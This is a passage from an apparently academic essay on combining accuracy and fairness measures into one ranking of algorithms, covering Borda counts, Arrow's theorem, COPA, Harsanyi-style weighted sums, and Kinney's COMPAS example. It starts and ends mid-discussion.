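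They struggled to decide whether to measure fairness at all, because a number could encourage false claims of fairness, but they preferred an imperfect metric to none. In their view, a poor result shows that a model has room for improvement, but a good result doesn't show that the model is fair. Some of the imperfections are simple errors. Facebook AI gives the example of software that always replaces "his" with "her", which turns "this cat is his" into the ungrammatical "this cat is her".

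### What became of the leaderboard

Dynaboard was part of Dynabench, a platform where people wrote test examples designed to fool the models. Facebook later handed Dynabench to MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs machine-learning benchmarks, and Facebook Research's *dynabench* code repository now directs contributors to MLCommons. MLCommons put Dynabench into a working group on data for machine learning. The group's page, *Data-centric ML*, lists plans to add three tasks a year and find sustainable funding, but it does not mention the Dynascore. In 2026 the list of benchmarks on the MLCommons website included neither Dynabench nor Dynaboard. No public announcement seems to have been made that the leaderboard had closed.

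*Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) also applied the formula to search systems, again with half the weight on performance, and showed how two existing leaderboards would look if they ranked systems by Dynascore. The other measures were cost and latency, the time a system takes to respond.

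## Why not combine only the rankings?

Changing a measure's units doesn't change the rankings. A still comes last on a gap whether the agency writes it as .25 or as 25 percentage points. The agency could therefore avoid the problem of scales by treating the ranking on each measure as a ballot and counting the votes. In one counting method, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda studied in the eighteenth century, an algorithm earns one point for every rival it beats on a measure. With three algorithms, first, second and third place are worth 2, 1 and 0 points.

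| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision gap | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Selection gap | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total, three measures** | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| True positive gap | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False positive gap | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total, five measures** | 5 | **7** | 3 |

A wins when the rankings on the first three measures are combined, but B wins when all five are, so the choice of measures acts as a hidden set of weights. Two of the five measures are gaps in error rates, where B is perfect. A supporter of A could add more measures of accuracy. A ranks first, B second and C last on the Brier score, the precision over both groups together, and the average of the true positive and true negative rates. With those three added, A leads again by 11 points to 10.

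The moral argument for giving each person one vote in an election doesn't apply to measures, because nobody is wronged if the true positive gap and the false positive gap are counted together as one vote. The agency could give some votes more weight than others, but then it would be choosing weights again.

Ranks also discard the size of every difference. A is .045 more accurate than B, and B is .010 more accurate than C, but each lead is worth one point. B's lead over C is 10 people in 1,000, which could easily disappear in another sample. If C had classified 11 more people correctly and its gaps had stayed the same, it would have beaten B 3 points to 2 on the three-measure list and become the agency's second choice.

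### Arrow's theorem with measures as voters

Pairwise majority is another way to count. It places one algorithm above another if it does better on more of the measures. Here are three invented algorithms, X, Y and Z, on which it fails:

| Measure | X | Y | Z | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | .82 | .80 | .78 | X, Y, Z |
| Selection gap | .20 | .06 | .10 | Y, Z, X |
| True positive gap | .08 | .12 | .02 | Z, X, Y |

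X beats Y on accuracy and the true positive gap, Y beats Z on accuracy and the selection gap, and Z beats X on both gaps. Whichever algorithm the agency adopts, another one does better on two of the three measures. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in majority voting in 1785.

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings avoids this kind of trouble. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, earlier writers had examined particular voting methods, whereas Arrow started from conditions that a good method should meet. For measures and algorithms, they are:

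- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if one algorithm is better than another on every measure, it ranks higher overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two algorithms depends only on how each measure orders those two.
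- Non-dictatorship: no single measure settles every comparison regardless of the others.

Arrow proved that with at least three algorithms and at least two measures, no rule meets all five conditions. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) adapts the proof to machine-learning benchmarks, and the main step uses the cycle above. A group of measures is decisive if the overall ranking must follow them whenever they agree. By weak Pareto, all the measures together are decisive. Any decisive group with more than one measure can be split into two parts. Suppose the first part ranks the algorithms X, Y, Z, the second ranks them Z, X, Y, and any measures outside the group rank them Y, Z, X.

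Both parts of the decisive group rank X above Y, so X is above Y overall. Therefore, X is above Z or Z is above Y in the overall ranking. If X is above Z, the overall ranking follows the first part against every other measure, because only the first part ranks X above Z. If Z is above Y, it follows the second part in the same way. By independence, the overall ranking follows that part on that pair wherever the third algorithm is ranked, and a further argument extends this to every pair. So each decisive group of two or more measures contains a smaller decisive group. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive measure, which is a dictator.

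Each simple rule violates a different condition. Pairwise majority can produce cycles, the Borda count fails independence, and ranking by accuracy alone makes accuracy a dictator.

### Do the conditions suit measures?

Arrow's theorem was originally about combining people's rankings. The philosopher Samir Okasha applied it to criteria, in a debate about how scientists choose between theories. Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists can agree on criteria such as accuracy and simplicity, weight them differently, and rationally choose different theories. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) points out that Kuhn's complaint was that there are too many acceptable rules for choosing a theory, whereas there are none if Arrow's conditions apply. Similarly, people who disagree about exchange rates between accuracy and fairness will defend different rankings of A, B and C, but if the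 agency uses only ranks, no rule meets all the conditions.

Michael Morreau and Jacob Stegenga criticised the analogy, and Okasha later replied to both. One objection concerns unrestricted domain. A voter could have had other preferences, but whether one theory is simpler than another doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, so simplicity can rank a given set of theories in only a few ways. Likewise, on the agency's data, accuracy can only rank A above B and B above C.

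This objection is weaker if the agency must publish its rule before it tests any algorithms, as a public body often would. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's reason for the condition was that people need a procedure before they know what the preferences are. The arithmetic that links the fairness measures doesn't rule out cycles either, because X, Y and Z are all possible for the 1,000 people in the running example. X would have 200 true positives and 48 false positives in group 1, and 108 and 40 in group 2. Y would have 175 and 38 in group 1, and 123 and 60 in group 2. Z would have 175 and 43 in group 1, and 108 and 60 in group 2.

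Still, many sets of rankings have enough structure to prevent cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) examines several kinds of structure, the best known being single-peakedness. Rankings are single-peaked if the algorithms can be arranged in a line so that, on every measure, performance gets worse in both directions away from the best one. With an odd number of measures, pairwise majority then always gives a consistent ranking. The rankings of A, B and C are single-peaked in that order because B never comes last on any of the five measures. Majority ranks them B, A, C on all five measures and A, B, C on the first three, so the agency would avoid a cycle, but the winner would still depend on which measures were on its list.

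Gordienko and colleagues also counted how often majority rule fails to give a consistent ranking on real data. They used HELM's results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with four accuracy metrics and two efficiency metrics (running time and output length). On formal logic, GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest output, and the three formed a cycle. Searching over models and metrics, they found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. But majority rule gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of 198,702 combinations of models, metrics and subjects. The rate was 100% for three accuracy metrics and 80.84% for one accuracy metric with both efficiency metrics.

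Cycles are therefore uncommon overall but more frequent when the metrics measure different things. None of the six metrics measured fairness, but an agency that combines accuracy with several fairness gaps is probably closer to the 80.84% case than to the 100% case.

### How extra algorithms change the order

Borda's points always give a ranking, but like min-max scaling they can reverse the order of two algorithms when a third one enters. On the three-measure list, A beats B by 4 points to 3. Suppose the vendor of B submits two more algorithms, E and F, both with a share correct below .70, a precision gap above .30 and a selection gap between .15 and .20. B is better than both on every measure. With five candidates, first place is worth 4 points and last place nothing:

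| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share correct | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Precision gap | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Selection gap | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **Total** | 8 | **9** | 8 |

B now wins, because E and F rank between B and A on the selection gap and below both on every other measure. B gains three points from each of them, and A gains two.

This also happens with real models. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 language models on high school world history by their average position on accuracy, time and length. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. Claude 3 Opus dropped from third place to fifth, behind two models that had ranked below it. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

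Zhang and Hardt had asked in 2024 which benchmarks suffer most from this. Their voters were tasks rather than measures. They studied eleven benchmarks that rank models by win rate, which gives the same order as Borda's points. One was HELM-fairness, with 14 tasks and 67 models. For each benchmark they calculated two numbers:

- Diversity is 0 if every task ranks the models identically and approaches 1 as the rankings become unrelated.
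- Sensitivity is how far the order of the top 20% of models can change when someone adds a selection of the other 80%. Zhang and Hardt searched for the most disruptive selection they could find.

For HELM-fairness, that means reordering about 13 leading models by choosing which of the other 54 or so to include. One version of sensitivity is the largest move by any model, divided by the largest possible move. More than half of the eleven benchmarks scored at least .5. In a list of 13, a score of .5 would mean that some model moved six places. Zhang and Hardt plot the result for HELM-fairness but don't give the number.

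More diverse benchmarks tended to be less stable. Zhang and Hardt found a correlation between diversity and sensitivity of .61 when they measured sensitivity by the share of pairs that changed order, and .50 when they used the largest change in rank. These correlations are moderate, and the two researchers had to fill in missing scores to calculate diversity. An agency needs an overall score only because its measures disagree. If the pattern carries over from tasks to measures, rank-based overall scores will tend to be least stable when that disagreement is greatest.

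### COPA

*COPA* (Javaloy, Vergari and Valera, 2025) tries to make use of the fact that a model's rank depends on the other models. It considers the case where someone must choose one model from hundreds. Position in a large pool has a clear meaning on any measure, since being in the top 10% for accuracy and being in the top 10% for fairness both describe a model's place in the same pool.

The method has two steps. First, it replaces a model's value on each measure k with the share of the pool that does better:

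$$u_k = \frac{\text{number of models that do better on measure } k}{\text{number of models in the pool}}.$$

The best model on a measure gets 0 and the median model gets about .5. The second step combines these positions, using weights that add up to 1 and a number p of at least 1:

$$\text{score} = \Big(\sum_k (w_k u_k)^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where lower is better. With p = 1, the score is a weighted average of positions, so equal weights give Borda's ranking. As p grows, the model's worst weighted position matters more, and at p = ∞ nothing else counts. The weights set an exchange rate between positions. With weights of .75 and .25, being in the top 25% on the first measure is worth as much as being in the top 75% on the second.

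Suppose the share correct and the selection gap have equal weights. A's positions on the two measures are 0 and .67, B's are .33 and .33, and C's are .67 and 0. With p = 1, all three tie at .33. With p = ∞, B wins with .17, against .33 for A and C, because it has no bad position. But if we add D, the useless algorithm from the min-max example, with a share correct of .60 and a selection gap of .05, B and C tie at .25. If we also add a slightly worse copy of D, with a share correct of .59 and a gap of .06, C wins with .20 against B's .30.

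Three algorithms are far too few for COPA, which treats the pool as a random sample from a larger population. The standard error of an estimated position can be as high as .29 with three algorithms, but no higher than .03 with 240.

Javaloy and colleagues tested the method on fairness with a pool of 240 image classifiers. They trained the classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using FairGrad, a method with a setting, ε, that limits how unfair a classifier may be. They tried 24 values of ε with ten random starting points each. They then set p = ∞ and varied α, the weight on fairness, over 50 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. The selected models were spread along the whole range of Pareto-optimal trade-offs between accuracy and equal opportunity, and α = .5 selected one from the middle. With unscaled values, the most accurate model was selected every time. Dividing each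 value's distance from the best by the best value selected only models at the two extremes. But they report that min-max scaling also worked well, so this experiment gives only weak evidence that ranks are needed.

The spread also depends on how the pool was built. Of the 24 values of ε, 19 were below .1, so most of the classifiers were trained under tight limits on unfairness. A classifier therefore had to be quite fair to rank in the fairer half of the pool. If the 24 values had been spaced evenly between 0 and 1, the same weight, α = .5, would probably have selected a less fair model.

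In a second version of the test, models needed an accuracy above .845 and an equal opportunity gap below .02. COPA again gave a sensible spread among the models that qualified. But Javaloy and colleagues included the disqualified models when they calculated the rankings, so those models still influenced the choice. They also tested smaller pools. On an artificial set of trade-offs, cutting the sample from 240 points to 12 barely changed the results. But those samples were drawn at random, so the test doesn't show what happens when a vendor deliberately chooses extra algorithms to submit to a tender.

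Replacing scores with ranks can also change a published order considerably. DecodingTrust, a benchmark of the trustworthiness of language models, averages scores for eight aspects, including fairness. When Javaloy and colleagues averaged the models' ranks instead, two GPT models fell almost ten places out of 55, and Vicuna and MPT rose by about ten. GPT-4, which does badly on fairness, fell further as p increased. Javaloy and colleagues warn that ranks disregard the size of differences and advise users to check the original values before deciding.

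### Rankings for people who disagree

Some leaderboards, such as LMArena, rank language models by people's votes. An LMArena user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed language models and picks the better one. The site then fits a statistical model, Bradley–Terry, that gives each language model a single quality score. In early 2026, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues argued in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* that one score can hide the preferences of a large minority. Suppose 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. Bradley–Terry puts a, b and c on top, although these are the three models the minority likes least.

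Haghtalab and colleagues propose a condition called local stability. A list of the top k models is locally stable if, for each model left off, at most 1/k of users prefer it to every model on the list. In the example, the list of a, b and c fails because 40% of users prefer f to all three, and the limit is one third. A list of a, b and f would pass.

The paper's simulation of users covered 20 models and 20 categories of prompt, based on LMArena's data. When users within a category had similar tastes, the Bradley–Terry ranking broke the condition for the top four and the top five. Rankings from the paper's own two algorithms met it at every length. One of these algorithms also has a proven guarantee, although it is much looser than local stability itself.

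The idea suits leaderboards because different users can pick different models from the top of the list. It is less useful to an agency that must apply one algorithm to everyone. For k = 1, the limit is 1/1, or 100% of users, so Haghtalab and colleagues' condition allows any model to take first place.

### Using the size of differences

Arrow left out the sizes of differences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Okasha thinks the most promising way around Arrow's theorem is the one the economist Amartya Sen developed, which gives the rule more information than rankings. This approach suits measures of algorithms better than people's preferences, since anyone can check that A's lead over B in accuracy is 4.5 times B's lead over C.

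Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds when we know the sizes of each voter's preferences but can't compare them between voters. The measures play the role of voters here, so even if the agency knows how much the algorithms differ on each measure, it must still decide how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in each fairness gap.

The measures are all proportions of people, but they don't share a unit, because a change of .01 represents a different number of people in each. For the share correct, it represents 10 of the 1,000 people. For the selection gap, it takes 5 more or fewer flags in one group, and for the true positive gap, it takes only 2.5 in group 1 or 1.5 in group 2. Even if the counts were equal, the agency would still have to decide whether a wrong prediction matters as much as a flag that widens the gap between the groups.

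Grades require less precision. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* proposes them as a way around Arrow's result for scientific theories, and Boyer Kassem (2026) also discusses grading in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*. The agency might grade each algorithm as good, acceptable or poor on every measure. It would still be comparing measures, though more coarsely, because it would have to decide which selection gap is as acceptable as a share correct of .76.

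If the agency can compare differences across measures, it can add the measures up. But it would need a further argument, such as the economist John Harsanyi's theorem, to show that the overall score has to be a sum.

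## Must the overall score be a weighted sum?

Kinney argues that the overall score must be a weighted sum, at least for anyone who accepts one principle about uncertain choices. The sum adds the utilities of the measures rather than the measures themselves, so each measure first needs a utility function.

Suppose each measure is signed so that higher values are better, with a selection gap of .25 entered as −.25. For each measure M, the agency picks a function u that gives how good each value is. u must increase with M, but it can do so at any rate. An agency that sees little point in narrowing an already small gap can use a function that flattens near zero.

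The shape of the curve can change which algorithm ranks first, even though the overall score is still a weighted sum. In the min-max comparison of accuracy and the selection gap, B's gap of .10 scored .60, and B finished behind A and C, which tied at .50 overall. If the agency thinks a gap of .10 is nearly as good as none and scores it .95 instead, B's overall score is .57 and B comes first.

Kinney then imagines one evaluator for each measure, who cares only about that measure. The evaluators have to compare lotteries, which are options with uncertain results but known probabilities. Adopting an algorithm is a bit like choosing a lottery, since the agency knows how the algorithm did on past cases but not how it will do on next year's. Each evaluator prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility on her own measure.

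The principle that Kinney asks us to accept is Pareto indifference. If every one of these evaluators is indifferent between two lotteries, then the two are equally good overall. Kinney defends it as a minimal egalitarian commitment, because it gives every evaluator's interest equal consideration before anyone knows how the lotteries will turn out. The result is that the overall score must have the form

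$$\text{Overall} = \alpha + \sum_M w_M\,u_M(\text{value of } M),$$

where α is a constant and each w is a weight. Kinney deliberately leaves open what the weights should be.

The theorem behind this comes from John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Harsanyi assumed that each member of a society, and a moral observer judging for the whole society, ranks lotteries by expected utility. Given Pareto indifference, the observer's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi used this result to argue for utilitarianism. Kinney replaces the people with measures, much as Okasha did with Arrow's theorem.

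### Why the score has to be additive

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) prove the theorem with very little mathematics in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. The main step of their proof compares two coin tosses. Suppose there are only two measures, accuracy and fairness, and each is either bad (0) or good (1).

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | accurate and fair (1, 1) | neither (0, 0) |
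| Second lottery | accurate but unfair (1, 0) | fair but inaccurate (0, 1) |

The evaluator who cares only about accuracy has a 50% chance of getting it in either lottery, so she is indifferent. So is the one who cares only about fairness. By Pareto indifference, the two lotteries are equally good overall. Write f for the overall value of each combination. If the overall value of a lottery is its expected value, then

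$$\tfrac12 f(1,1) + \tfrac12 f(0,0) = \tfrac12 f(1,0) + \tfrac12 f(0,1).$$

Doubling both sides and rearranging gives

$$f(1,1) - f(0,1) = f(1,0) - f(0,0).$$

The left side is what accuracy adds to a fair algorithm, and the right side is what it adds to an unfair one, so accuracy is worth the same amount in both cases. If w₁ is that amount and w₂ is the corresponding amount for fairness, the overall value of any combination (x, y) is f(0,0) + w₁x + w₂y, which is a weighted sum.

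Real measures take many values, but the same coin-toss argument applies to any two values of accuracy and any two of fairness. So the overall score is always the sum of a part that depends only on accuracy and a part that depends only on fairness.

The last step is to show that the accuracy part is the accuracy utility times a weight. Suppose the utility scale runs from 0 for the worst possible accuracy to 1 for the best, and a share correct of .80 has a utility of .7. The accuracy evaluator is then indifferent between .80 for certain and a 70% chance of the best accuracy with a 30% chance of the worst. If fairness is the same in all three outcomes, the fairness evaluator is indifferent too. By Pareto indifference, a share correct of .80 must then also lie 70% of the way from worst to best in the overall score.

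In Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's version, an algorithm that is worst on both measures has an overall value of 0, and one that is best on both has an overall value of 1. The weight of accuracy is the overall value of an algorithm that is best on accuracy and worst on fairness.

### Expected value is a premise too

Kinney states Pareto indifference as the only requirement on the overall score, but the proof also depends on ranking lotteries by their expected overall score. Kinney builds this second requirement into the definitions, where it is easy to miss.

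Without it, the conclusion doesn't follow. Consider a rule that calculates a lottery's expected utility on each measure and takes the lower of the two. Both lotteries in the table get .5. The rule always satisfies Pareto indifference, because it depends only on the evaluators' expected utilities. But it isn't a weighted sum, since it gives (1, 1) a score of 1 and the other three combinations a score of 0.

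This rule values the second lottery at .5 although both possible results are worth 0, which looks like a mistake. The economist Peter Diamond gave a well-known defence of something similar for people in 1967. He argued that when only one of two people can have a benefit, tossing a coin for it can be better than handing it to either of them, because the toss gives both a fair chance. His argument doesn't carry over to accuracy and fairness measures, because nobody owes a measure a fair chance. If an accurate but unfair algorithm and a fair but inaccurate one are both worthless to the agency, then choosing between them at random is worthless too, so the expected-value premise is easier to defend for measures than for people.

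D'Aspremont and Mongin (2018) show in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that, in their version of the theorem, the central condition behind expected utility is equivalent to the one economists use to express that differences in utility are comparable between people. An agency that accepts Kinney's premises has therefore already agreed that a step on one measure can be compared with a step on another, but it still has to work out how much of one measure is worth a given amount of the other.

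The evaluators must also agree on the probabilities. Imaginary evaluators who stand for one agency's concerns all use the agency's probabilities, but real committee members may disagree. Suppose an untested algorithm will be either accurate but unfair, with a utility of 1 on accuracy and 0 on fairness, or fair but inaccurate, with the reverse. One member cares about accuracy and gives the first result a probability of .8, while another cares about fairness and gives the second a probability of .8. Both prefer this algorithm to a proven one with a utility of .6 on each measure. But their probabilities can't both be right, and whatever the true probability is, the untested algorithm's expected utilities on the two measures add up to 1, while the proven algorithm's add up to 1.2.

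Harsanyi's theorem doesn't extend well to people with different beliefs. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, regard this as a serious limit. An agency therefore can't use the theorem to justify adding up the preferences of real stakeholders who disagree about what an algorithm will do.

The theorem also requires the utilities to represent preferences between lotteries. In the earlier example, the agency gave a selection gap of .10 a utility of .95. For the theorem, this must mean that the fairness evaluator is indifferent between a certain gap of .10 and a lottery with a 95% chance of no gap and a 5% chance of a gap of .25. The agency may have meant only that a gap of .10 does little harm. Sen and the economist John Weymark made a similar objection to Harsanyi. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*,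 summarises their objection as the claim that Harsanyi showed at most that overall good is a sum of utilities derived from choices between lotteries, and gave no reason to think that these utilities measure well-being. If the agency drew its curves without thinking about risk, the theorem gives it no reason to add those curves rather than others.

### Nothing yet makes the weights positive

Pareto indifference concerns only ties. A score that gives accuracy a weight of −1 and ignores everything else satisfies it perfectly well, and ranks C first and A last because C makes the most mistakes. So does a score that gives every algorithm the same value. Kinney's proposition accordingly allows any real number as a weight. Getting sensible weights takes a stronger principle, and economists have worked out which principle yields which weights:

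| Principle | What it requires | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | equally good on every measure means equally good overall | any |
| Pareto weak preference | at least as good on every measure means at least as good overall | zero or positive |
| Weak Pareto, with one agreed pair | better on every measure means better overall | zero or positive, not all zero |
| Strong Pareto | as in Pareto weak preference, and also better overall if better on at least one measure | all positive |

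These results are in *A note on affine aggregation* (De Meyer and Mongin, 1995), and they all assume that the overall score ranks lotteries by expected value. Strong Pareto seems hard to reject here. If two algorithms differ only in the true positive gap, and the agency listed that gap because it matters, the one with the smaller gap should score higher.

De Meyer and Mongin show that weak Pareto also leads to a weighted sum, provided there is at least one pair of options that all the evaluators rank the same way. Kinney therefore concedes more than necessary in concluding that the case for a sum depends on preferring Pareto indifference to weak Pareto. The two principles are logically independent, and Kinney cites Weymark's proof that a score satisfying only weak Pareto need not be a weighted sum. De Meyer and Mongin add that Weymark's results on weak Pareto are identical to theirs.

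We already have such a pair for the share correct and the selection gap, because C beats the useless algorithm D on both. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* explains why one pair is enough, using a trick it calls sweetening the pot. Suppose every evaluator is indifferent between lotteries P and Q. We then give P a tiny chance of yielding C instead of its usual result, and give Q the same chance of yielding D. Every evaluator now prefers P, so by weak Pareto P is better overall. This holds however tiny the chance is, so the original Q can't have been better than the original P. Swapping C and D shows that the original P can't have been better than the original Q either. The two must therefore have been equally good, which is Pareto indifference.

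De Meyer and Mongin's exception has two evaluators with exactly opposite preferences. The evaluators never both prefer the same option, so weak Pareto never applies, and the overall score can depend on something neither of them cares about. This can't happen in Kinney's framework, where the measures can take any combination of values, so one option can be better than another on all of them. Weak Pareto would therefore have given Kinney a weighted sum and also ruled out negative weights.

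The weights may also not be unique. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives the usual condition for them to be unique up to a common factor: for every evaluator, there must be two lotteries between which she has a preference and all the others are indifferent. In the running example, the Brier score of each algorithm's flags equals the share wrong. An agency that listed both measures, with straight-line utilities, could move weight from one to the other without changing any overall score, so it would be pointless to ask which of the two matters more.

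### When both things go wrong at once

The main ethical objection to the argument is that it judges options by their prospects rather than by how they turn out. Kinney takes it from *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve 2012), which describes two children, Adam and Bill, who are about to go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can give both of them one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with considerably impaired sight, a utility of .8. The second fully restores one child's sight (1) and leaves the other's severely impaired (.65), with each child equally likely to be the one cured. The second medicine's expected utility is .825 for each child, so someone looking after only Adam's interests would choose it, as would someone looking after only Bill's.

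Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think Teresa should choose the first medicine. They assume that she gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. If she knew which of Adam and Bill the second medicine would cure, she would choose the first for the sake of the other. She already knows that she would choose the first medicine if she had full information, so she should choose it now.

They don't dispute Harsanyi's mathematics, but in a footnote they use his theorem to argue against one of its premises. A weighted sum gives each person's utility a fixed weight, however badly off that person is. If the worse off should have priority, the weighted sum is wrong, so at least one of the theorem's premises must be wrong too. They reject the premise that an option with a higher expected utility for everyone is better.

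Kinney replies that this objection is powerful when the utilities belong to real people, because people are separate and one person's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss. But the one-measure evaluators are only a device. If they existed, Kinney writes, we would consider them "viciously myopic", and nobody is wronged when one of them is disappointed. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve give this reply some support, since they say their argument doesn't apply when only one person's interests are at stake.

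But their principle about full information isn't limited to cases with several people. Suppose one algorithm is certain to have a utility of .8 on both accuracy and fairness, and another is equally likely to have 1 on accuracy and .65 on fairness or the reverse. An agency that favours balance might choose the first algorithm whichever way the second turned out. By the same reasoning as Teresa's, it should then choose the first one now. No weighted sum with positive weights can rank the first algorithm above both possible results of the second, because those results average .825 times the sum of the weights, while the first algorithm scores .8 times that sum. Kinney's reply removes one reason for favouring balance, that somebody loses out, but the agency may have others.

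One reason is that the measures summarise what happens to people. Suppose a clinic can buy one of two systems for picking patients for early treatment, and each of two groups includes 100 patients who need the treatment. Each system has two equally likely results, and the table shows how many of the patients in need it would flag under each result.

| | First possible result | Second possible result |
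|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 80 in group 1, 80 in group 2 | 80 in group 1, 40 in group 2 |
| System 2 | 100 in group 1, 60 in group 2 | 60 in group 1, 60 in group 2 |

Both systems have an even chance of flagging 160 patients or 120, and an even chance of a true positive gap of 0 or .40. An evaluator who cares only about the number flagged, or only about the gap, must therefore be indifferent between them, whatever the evaluator's utility function. By Pareto indifference, the two systems are equally good.

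A doctor could reasonably disagree. System 1 has a 50% chance of missing 60 of the 100 patients in group 2, while System 2 never misses more than 40 in either group. With System 1, the poor total and the wide gap occur together, and both harm the same patients. Even if the two evaluators are imaginary, these patients are real, and a concern for whoever ends up worst off applies to them as much as to Adam and Bill. So Kinney's reply seems to leave the problem unsolved for most fairness gaps, because it works only for measures that nobody's welfare depends on.

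### Utilities that depend on several measures

Kinney has another way to handle the clinic. The proof works for any list of utility functions, including functions of several measures at once, and Kinney says each function was limited to one measure only to simplify the exposition. The clinic could add an evaluator who cares about the number of patients flagged in the worse-served group. That number is the total minus the difference between the groups, all divided by two, so it depends on both measures. If her utility drops steeply at low numbers, she prefers System 2. Pareto indifference then doesn't apply, because the evaluators are no longer all indifferent, and the clinic can prefer System 2 while still using a weighted sum.

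This rescue is expensive. Take the case where accuracy and fairness are each 0 or 1, and suppose the agency thinks an algorithm is worth something only if it is both accurate and fair. Then f(1,1) = 1 and the other three values are 0, which the coin-toss argument ruled out. Now add a third evaluator whose utility is xy, or 1 if both measures are good and 0 otherwise. The overall score becomes

$$f(x,y) = \alpha + w_1 x + w_2 y + w_3\,xy.$$

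With w₃ = 1 and the other three numbers at 0, this formula gives exactly the score the agency wanted. Because it has four adjustable numbers, it can fit any four values of f, so the theorem no longer excludes any score.

The same thing can happen with measures that take many values. If the list may include an evaluator whose utility function is the agency's own overall score, then every overall score is a weighted sum with one term. Requiring a weighted sum then doesn't exclude non-additive rules, such as judging an algorithm by its worst measure.

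So the theorem constrains the agency only after the agency has decided what goes on the list. If each utility depends on only one measure, the constraint is strong, because a given improvement in accuracy must be worth the same at every level of fairness. That is often implausible. Most people, for example, would give an algorithm that flags nobody little credit for its zero gaps, because the value they place on a small gap depends on how useful the algorithm is. If the agency includes a few carefully chosen interactions, the constraint is weaker but still useful, because anyone who departs from the simple sum has to say which measures interact and how.

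### The COMPAS illustration

Kinney applies the formula to 7,212 cases from the Broward County data that ProPublica collected. COMPAS returns a score rather than a probability, so Kinney divides each score by ten, except that a score of 10 becomes .9999. A defendant with a score of 7 therefore counts as having a 70% chance of reoffending. This is a rough assumption, because the scores are deciles, which give a defendant's position in a ranking.

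Three measures go into the overall score:

| Measure | Value | Reciprocal utility |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (summed over both outcomes) | −.459 | 2.18 |
| Logarithmic score | −.740 | 1.35 |
| Equal opportunity | −.145 | 6.90 |

All three are negative, and zero is the best possible value. The conversion to probabilities probably makes COMPAS look less accurate than it is. A forecaster who gave every defendant a 50% chance would have a logarithmic score of −.693, slightly better than COMPAS.

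Kinney appears to treat not reoffending as the positive outcome, so the equal opportunity figure is the difference in the average risk assigned to people who did not reoffend, which was nearly 44% for Black defendants and 29% for everyone else. In the terms used for A, B and C, it is closer to a false positive gap than a true positive gap.

Kinney defines the utility of each measure as 1 divided by the size of its value, as shown in the last column. The three weights must be positive and add up to 1, so the overall score is a weighted average of 2.18, 1.35 and 6.90. It is 3.48 with equal weights and rises towards 6.90 as more of the weight goes to equal opportunity. Someone who cared only about equal opportunity would therefore give COMPAS a higher score than anyone else would, although COMPAS is notorious for its unfairness to Black defendants.

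Kinney finds this strange too, and suggests two responses. One is to accept that COMPAS is even more inaccurate than it is unfair. The other is to change the utility function for equal opportunity so that it penalizes unfairness more. Kinney replaces 1/.145 with its natural logarithm, which lowers the utility from 6.90 to 1.93. The highest rating now comes from someone who cares only about the Brier score.

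A simpler explanation is that the oddity comes from the units, which can change the ratings even when COMPAS stays the same. If we express the equal opportunity gap as 14.5 percentage points, its reciprocal is .07 instead of 6.90, and the person who cares only about equal opportunity gives COMPAS the lowest rating of all. If we calculate the Brier score for one outcome instead of two, its value halves and its utility doubles to 4.36.

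The choice of zero point also matters. Adding 10 to the utility of every Brier score wouldn't change how anyone with fixed weights ranks a set of algorithms, because each algorithm's overall score would rise by the same amount. But it would raise the Brier-only rating of COMPAS to 12.18, well above the rest. So we can't infer whether COMPAS is more inaccurate than unfair from one person's score for it being higher than another's. Kinney warns in the same paper that a single overall score means very little by itself, and is useful for comparing algorithms under fixed weights and utility functions. The illustration instead holds the algorithm fixed and varies the weights.

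The repair doesn't do what Kinney wants, either. A logarithm gives lower numbers than a reciprocal, but it also falls more slowly as the gap widens, for any gap below 1. At the same weight, it therefore punishes a wider gap less. We can see this by comparing A and C on the Brier score and the true positive gap, with Kinney's conventions:

| | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | −.39 | −.50 |
| Its reciprocal utility | 2.56 | 2.00 |
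| True positive gap | .20 | .073 |
| Its reciprocal utility | 5.00 | 13.64 |
| Its logarithmic utility | 1.61 | 2.61 |

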